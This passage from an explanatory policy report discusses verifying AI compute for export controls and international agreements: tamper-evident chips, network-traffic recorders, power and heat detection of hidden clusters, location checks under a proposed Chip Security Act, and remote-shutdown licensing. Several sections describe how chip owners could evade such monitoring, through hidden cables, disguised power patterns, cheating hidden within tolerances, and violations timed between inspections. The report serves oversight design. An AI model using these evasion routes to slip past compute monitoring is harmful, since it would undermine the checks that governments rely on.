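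A government could also plant a flaw in every chip at the factory, before anyone seals the enclosure, so it would not need to open the enclosure later. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than tampering with individual chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It proposes that neutral bodies carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

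These mechanisms may also arrive too late for the countries that now dominate chipmaking to insist on them. Ansari estimates that their influence could fade by about 2032 pessimistically, or 2036 optimistically. If work began in early 2027 and took the five and a half to eight years that CNAS's estimates imply, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari's dates are rough judgments about manufacturing and politics, but if they are right, there is little time to delay.

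### Checks outside the chip

States could avoid relying on a rival's chips by placing the monitoring equipment outside them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent approaches. Only one relies on security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

One such device would record the network traffic between a cluster's servers. It could keep hashes of the traffic while the owner stored the traffic itself. If the owner later altered the stored traffic, it would no longer match the hashes. An inspector would choose a few periods at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data. Computers that both sides trusted would then repeat those parts of the declared work and compare the results.

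Repeating a small share of the work could be enough. As in the search for broken seals, an inspector who checks 300 random segments of a training run has a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false. For a run of 10,000 segments, that takes about 3% of the original computing. The same calculation on many chips doesn't always give the same result, so the inspector has to allow small differences between the repeated and original results, and the owner might try to hide cheating within that allowance.

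The recorder needs its own key and seal, but it is much simpler than an AI chip, the inspectors can supply it, and both sides can examine its design. Its main weakness is that it records only the traffic on the cables it monitors. An owner could add a hidden cable, or do secret work within a single rack whose internal links bypass the recorder. Inspectors would have to check the wiring, and a recorder can't reveal a data center they don't know about.

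Electricity use can help find a hidden cluster of chips. Ten thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 7 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. Infrared images can also reveal the heat. But Ansari notes that electricity use alone can't distinguish AI training from scientific computing, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Software that classifies work from power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative tests. But when training is rare, most of the jobs it flags can be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both training and other jobs, it will find 95 of the runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs. It could help inspectors decide where to look, but a treaty couldn't count each flag as a violation. An owner might also disguise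 the pattern, and nobody has systematically tested this.

### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari prefers tamper evidence to absolute tamper-proofing. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material but does not prevent a state from seizing it. A government could still tamper with its chips, but it would risk discovery.

The argument is convincing for a state that admits inspectors and wants to keep the agreement. It is weaker when a violation takes less time than the interval between inspections. Suppose inspectors make an average of four surprise visits a year, at random times, and any visit during a violation exposes it. The chance of a visit during a 29-day training run is about 27%, or 61% with 12 visits a year. Inspectors might still find broken seals afterward, but the state would already have the model and could copy it.

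Tamper resistance can make up some of the difference by slowing the attack. If unlocking each chip took four hours and 20 teams worked around the clock, they would need 83 days for 10,000 chips. The violation would then last 112 days including the training run, and four visits a year would have a 71% chance of exposing it. The real chance would be lower, because a visit early in the violation might miss the first few broken seals. A treaty still needs resistance that lasts long enough for inspectors to arrive and other governments to respond. Export licensing depends on resistance even more, because inspectors can't visit smuggled chips.

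### The objection that tracking won't work

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

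Foster cosponsors the bill, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's later actions are stronger evidence for his account. The Standard reports that on 30 November Nvidia required some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software and signaled that it might support government limits on exports to US adversaries, a notable change for the company. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, reports in *The Chip Security Act* that a small team demonstrated delay-based location on an H100, with a median accuracy of about 60 miles.

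This makes it hard to defend the claim that basic location checks are infeasible, but calling them "untested" is still partly fair, because no public test has shown how well Nvidia's system withstands an owner who tries to extract a key or forward messages. The industry might also be right about chips designed to stop working without a license, which the Act doesn't require.

Cost may matter less than the industry suggests. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that location signals were the cheapest of the options and, in MIT Technology Review's account, the hardest to evade. Software can check thousands of chips at little extra cost, while inspectors must be paid for travel and working hours at every audit.

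### Backdoors and remote shutdown

Nvidia's stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the related objection that adding location checks could create weaknesses in the systems the chips power, including systems in allied countries.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as requiring such mechanisms, which doesn't by itself prohibit a chipmaker from adding one. Even so, a chip can sign a reply to a nonce without accepting any command to stop. A designer can keep the risk small by preventing the location software from changing the chip's settings, as Nvidia says it has done with Fleet Intelligence.

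The objection is much stronger against compulsory operating licenses, because withholding a license is meant to stop the chip. Foster's planned bill would need a separate answer to it, since supporters of the Act defend it largely by arguing that it contains no off-switch.

Chinese officials and state media object to both the tracking and its purpose. In a commentary, China's state broadcaster CGTN (2025) asked whether embedded tracking was a legitimate security policy or an abuse of state power. When senators moved to put the three measures into the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). China has an obvious interest in opposing controls aimed at it, but any foreign buyer could share the worry that Washington might later turn a tracking system into a licensing system.

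### Misuse by the authorizer

A body that can refuse licenses can use that power for purposes unrelated to AI safety. A government might threaten to shut down another country's chips during a trade dispute, or a large AI company might persuade a regulator to delay licenses for smaller competitors. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist such control, and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a member's reactors remotely.

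The usual response is to divide the power. Petrie and colleagues propose that operating licenses require approval from all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. Ansari considers shared control of training speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has decided what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

Limiting the mechanism to reporting reduces the danger, but a hostile government could still use a registry of chip locations to find a country's most valuable computers. The flexHEG designers propose location checks that reveal less, for example by confirming that a chip is inside a permitted region without giving its address.

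### Lost sales and other suppliers

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip bills with a law he voted for in 1998 that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then advertised satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears that AI chip buyers will likewise turn to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

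Huawei's growth is better evidence about sales bans than about tracking. It happened while the United States was restricting sales to China, and before any law required location checks. The Business Times, which supports tighter rules, accepts that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market where it can improve its chips. A location check on a chip in Malaysia wouldn't have the same effect unless it discouraged Malaysian buyers. CNAS argues that reliable checks might even increase sales, because officials could approve buyers they now refuse.

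The satellite comparison fits licensing better. A company planning a data center for five years may prefer a slower chip that nobody can switch off. How many buyers would choose the slower chip depends on how much slower it is and how much they trust the authorizer. There is no sales evidence yet because no AI chip carries such a license.

Ansari cites an economic model in which very strict export controls encourage a rival to develop its own chips faster, while lenient ones let smuggling continue. This favors checks that place little burden on honest buyers, such as timed signals, over rules that interrupt their work.

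### Chips that carry no mechanism

A mechanism designed for future chips would not cover chips already sold. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that Nvidia could use a firmware update to add location checks to exported chips, because those chips already have the necessary security features. A smuggler could refuse the update, but if a chip never reported after a deadline, officials could treat that as a reason to investigate its original buyer.

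Audits can cover older chips without modifying them, as long as officials know who bought the chips. An agreement between states would need more than sales records. Each side would have to declare its existing chips, let inspectors count them, and explain any that had broken or disappeared. Otherwise a government could put mechanisms on its new chips while secretly training a model on its old ones.

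Chips made elsewhere are harder to cover. An American law can require Nvidia to protect a key and answer location checks, but it can't require Huawei to do the same. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Huawei would ship more than a million AI chips a year in China. An agreement that limited China's training runs would have to cover those chips too. Either China would have to be persuaded to build in a mechanism that the United States could examine, or the checks would have to be outside the chips.
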